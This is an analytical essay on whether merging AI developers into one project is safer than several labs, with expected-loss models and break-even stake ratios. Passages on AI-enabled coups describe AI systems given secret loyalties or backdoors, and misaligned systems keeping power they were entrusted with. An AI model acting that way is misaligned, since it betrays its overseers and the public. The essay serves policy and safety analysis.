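Opponents of a single project have compared it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even those who want to use it for good. People behave well partly because they depend on others who have similar amounts of power. The leaders of a project that had become more powerful than everyone else would no longer have that reason to behave well, and their judgment could worsen without their noticing. The project might also attract people who already wanted power.

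On this view, a single project would take away people's freedom even if its leaders behaved well, because everyone else would live at their mercy, just as a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Two or three projects would reduce the problem, although they could collude. The argument doesn't settle whether to build a single project, since the alternatives might be worse, but an estimate of accidents would leave out this loss of freedom.

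*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. A coup normally needs help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, the plotters would need fewer of them.

A merger could make such a coup easier. A single project has no commercial reason to sell its most advanced systems, so the plotters could be the only people with access to them. They could also give the systems secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the interests of a small group. For example, an AI adviser might subtly favour the plotters' plans or contain a backdoor that only they could use. Hadshar and Davidson think such loyalties would probably be harder to detect with fewer independent experts. They also point out that fierce competition could help a plotter, because a chief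 executive could use it as an excuse to skip checks.

A coup attempt might also make it easier for AI to take over. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and couldn't easily have people supervise those systems. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power. But if an AI seized a country for someone and then handed over control, that would be evidence that alignment was working. The risks of a human coup and an AI takeover therefore overlap, and we can't simply add them.

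### If losing control of AI is the greater danger

Concentrated human power matters only if people stay in control of AI. Someone who expects misaligned AI to take over unless development becomes much more careful might prefer almost any human leadership to an AI takeover.

Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points. If the takeover risk is 10% without a merger, merging removes two points of takeover risk and adds three points of dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk is 30%, merging removes six points and still adds three. Someone who thought a takeover was twice as bad as a dictatorship would favour the merger in both cases.

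Hadshar and Davidson would dispute the assumption that merging cuts takeover risk by a fifth. They don't expect a significant reduction, because a merger would probably intensify the race with China. If they are right, a higher estimate of takeover risk does little to strengthen the case for merging.

The spread of dangerous technology is another reason to merge projects. A commenter on Forethought's note argued that one project would be much more secure than several, and that people could wait a few more years for advanced AI. One of the authors replied that several projects only need to be secure enough for the risks involved, even if one project would be more secure. The author was less worried about the wait than about a large imbalance of power, which could make totalitarianism more likely even if the imbalance was brief. The commenter also cared about the risk of totalitarianism but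 considered access to AI minor by comparison, so they partly disagreed about whether limited access to AI leads to totalitarianism.

Who runs the project also matters. Another commenter had begun a similar post but stopped weighing the benefits of a merger because he expected President Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. The same concern applies to any government project, since voters and politicians can change its leaders. A reckless director would have a much higher error rate than the 15.9% used here. With several companies, a bad appointment at one leaves the others unchanged.

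### The break-even stake ratio

We can estimate an arrangement's expected loss by multiplying the probability of a wrong action by the stake. Write P₁ and H₁ for the probability and stake with separate developers, and P₂ and H₂ for the consolidated project. The project has the lower expected loss when:

P₂ × H₂ < P₁ × H₁

Dividing both sides by P₂ × H₁ gives:

H₂ / H₁ < P₁ / P₂

The right-hand side is the break-even stake ratio, which is how many times worse a wrong action by the project must be than one by a laboratory to offset the project's lower probability of taking one. For five laboratories with one decider each and a project with three required approvals, the earlier risks give a ratio of about 145 if errors are independent, about 12 at a correlation of 0.5, and 1 at a correlation of 1.

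In the election example, the project's stake was about 15 times as large. Merging therefore reduces the expected loss if errors are independent, but slightly increases it if they correlate at 0.5.

These ratios leave out people who can bypass the approvals. In the earlier example, each of the five laboratories has 20 such people, and each person has a 1% chance of wrongly publishing the weights. If they judge independently, the laboratories' total risk is 84.6%. A merged project that keeps 20 people with access has a risk of 18.5%, so the break-even ratio is only 4.6. If it keeps all 100, its risk is 63.5% and the ratio is 1.3.

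A merged project might train a more capable model with its pooled computing power. If publishing that model did twice as much harm as publishing a separate developer's model, merging would still be safer with 20 people able to publish it alone, but not with 100.

This table starts from the ratio of 4.6 and changes one input at a time. The correlation applies to leaders and approvers, while the people with access still err independently.

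| Input | Original value | New value | Break-even stake ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access in the merged project | 20 | 4 | 19.6 |
| | | 100 | 1.3 |
| Chance that each person with access wrongly publishes | 1% | 0.2% | 15.2 |
| | | 5% | 1.6 |
| Correlation between leaders' and approvers' errors | 0 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| | | 1 | 2.2 |
| Approvals the project requires | 3 | 1 | 2.7 |
| | | Enough to stop every mistake | 4.6 |
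| Approvals each laboratory requires | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Laboratories that merge | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| | | 9 | 5.2 |

The number of people with access to the merged project's weights affects the result most, followed closely by how likely each of them is to publish. Correlation had a large effect when official approvals were the only route, but here it cannot bring the ratio below 2.

Separate laboratories can improve their own practices as well. If each required two approvals and cut access to four people, their risk would fall from 84.6% to 28.0%. The next table compares this with a merged project that requires three approvals and gives access to either 100 people or four:

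| Arrangement | Poorly run | Well run |
|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories | 84.6% | 28.0% |
| One merged project | 63.5% | 4.3% |

Well-run laboratories are much less likely to publish by mistake than a poorly run merger. Hadshar and Davidson similarly judge that, in the wider dispute, the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters much more than whether developers merge, and they would rather improve both arrangements than push for one. A well-run merger has the lowest probability in the table, but well-run laboratories would have the lower expected loss if the merger's stake were more than about 6.5 times theirs.

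Developers outside the merger have to be counted carefully, because they exist in both arrangements and their stakes don't rise when others merge. Suppose there are four outside developers, each with one decider who has the usual error rate. If publication does harm only once, the ratio stays at 4.6. If the merged project's model is so much better that publishing it does full damage even after an outsider has published, the ratio falls to 2.3. Dividing one arrangement's total probability by the other's, with the outsiders included in both, would treat the outsiders' mistakes as though their stakes were as high as the merged project's.

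### Where expected loss misleads

Two arrangements can have the same expected loss but differ in whether people can recover when things go wrong. A 1% chance of permanent dictatorship has the same expected loss as a 50% chance of a disaster one-fiftieth as bad, but people can learn from the smaller disaster and change their institutions before the next one. Someone who wants to keep that ability should cap the probability of irreversible outcomes before comparing expected losses.

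The error rate also describes well-meaning people who make mistakes. Someone who wants to seize power needs only an opportunity, and better information about the harm won't stop them. Suppose each leader has a 2% chance of wanting to seize power. The chance that at least one leader does is 9.6% with five companies and 2% with a single director, so counting leaders favours the merger.

The chance that an attempt succeeds changes the result. Suppose a company's leader would succeed 5% of the time, because four rivals could expose or resist the attempt, while the project's director would succeed 50% of the time. The chance of a successful seizure is then 0.5% with five companies and 1% with the merged project. If the project also attracted ambitious people, making its director twice as likely to be one, the risk would reach 2%. Required approvals give some protection, but less if the director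 chooses the approvers.

A stake estimated for one number of rivals may also be wrong for another. Going from two companies to one removes the last competitor, whereas going from five to four still leaves each company with three. The best number of projects may therefore be neither one nor five.

Two merged projects that each require three approvals have a 0.8% chance of at least one mistaken release, twice the chance for one. Two are still better than one if having an equal rival reduces the harm each project could do by more than half. If each project also has 20 people who can bypass the approvals, the risk is 18.5% for one project and 33.6% for two, so the reduction would have to be more than about 45%. Nobody has measured how much a rival reduces the harm, and the effect probably differs between an accidental leak, which a rival can't undo, and a coup, which it might prevent.

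### Checking someone else's comparison

These questions apply to any claim that one project is safer than many, or the reverse:

- Does it count the same action on both sides?
- Does it count at the same level, either organisations on both sides or individuals on both sides?
- Does it cover the same period, including developers who could catch up within it?
- Does it include bypasses on both sides?
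- Does it state how strongly it assumes errors are correlated, and does it allow a higher value inside the project than between companies?
- Does it state how much harm each actor could do, and explain how a merger would change that?
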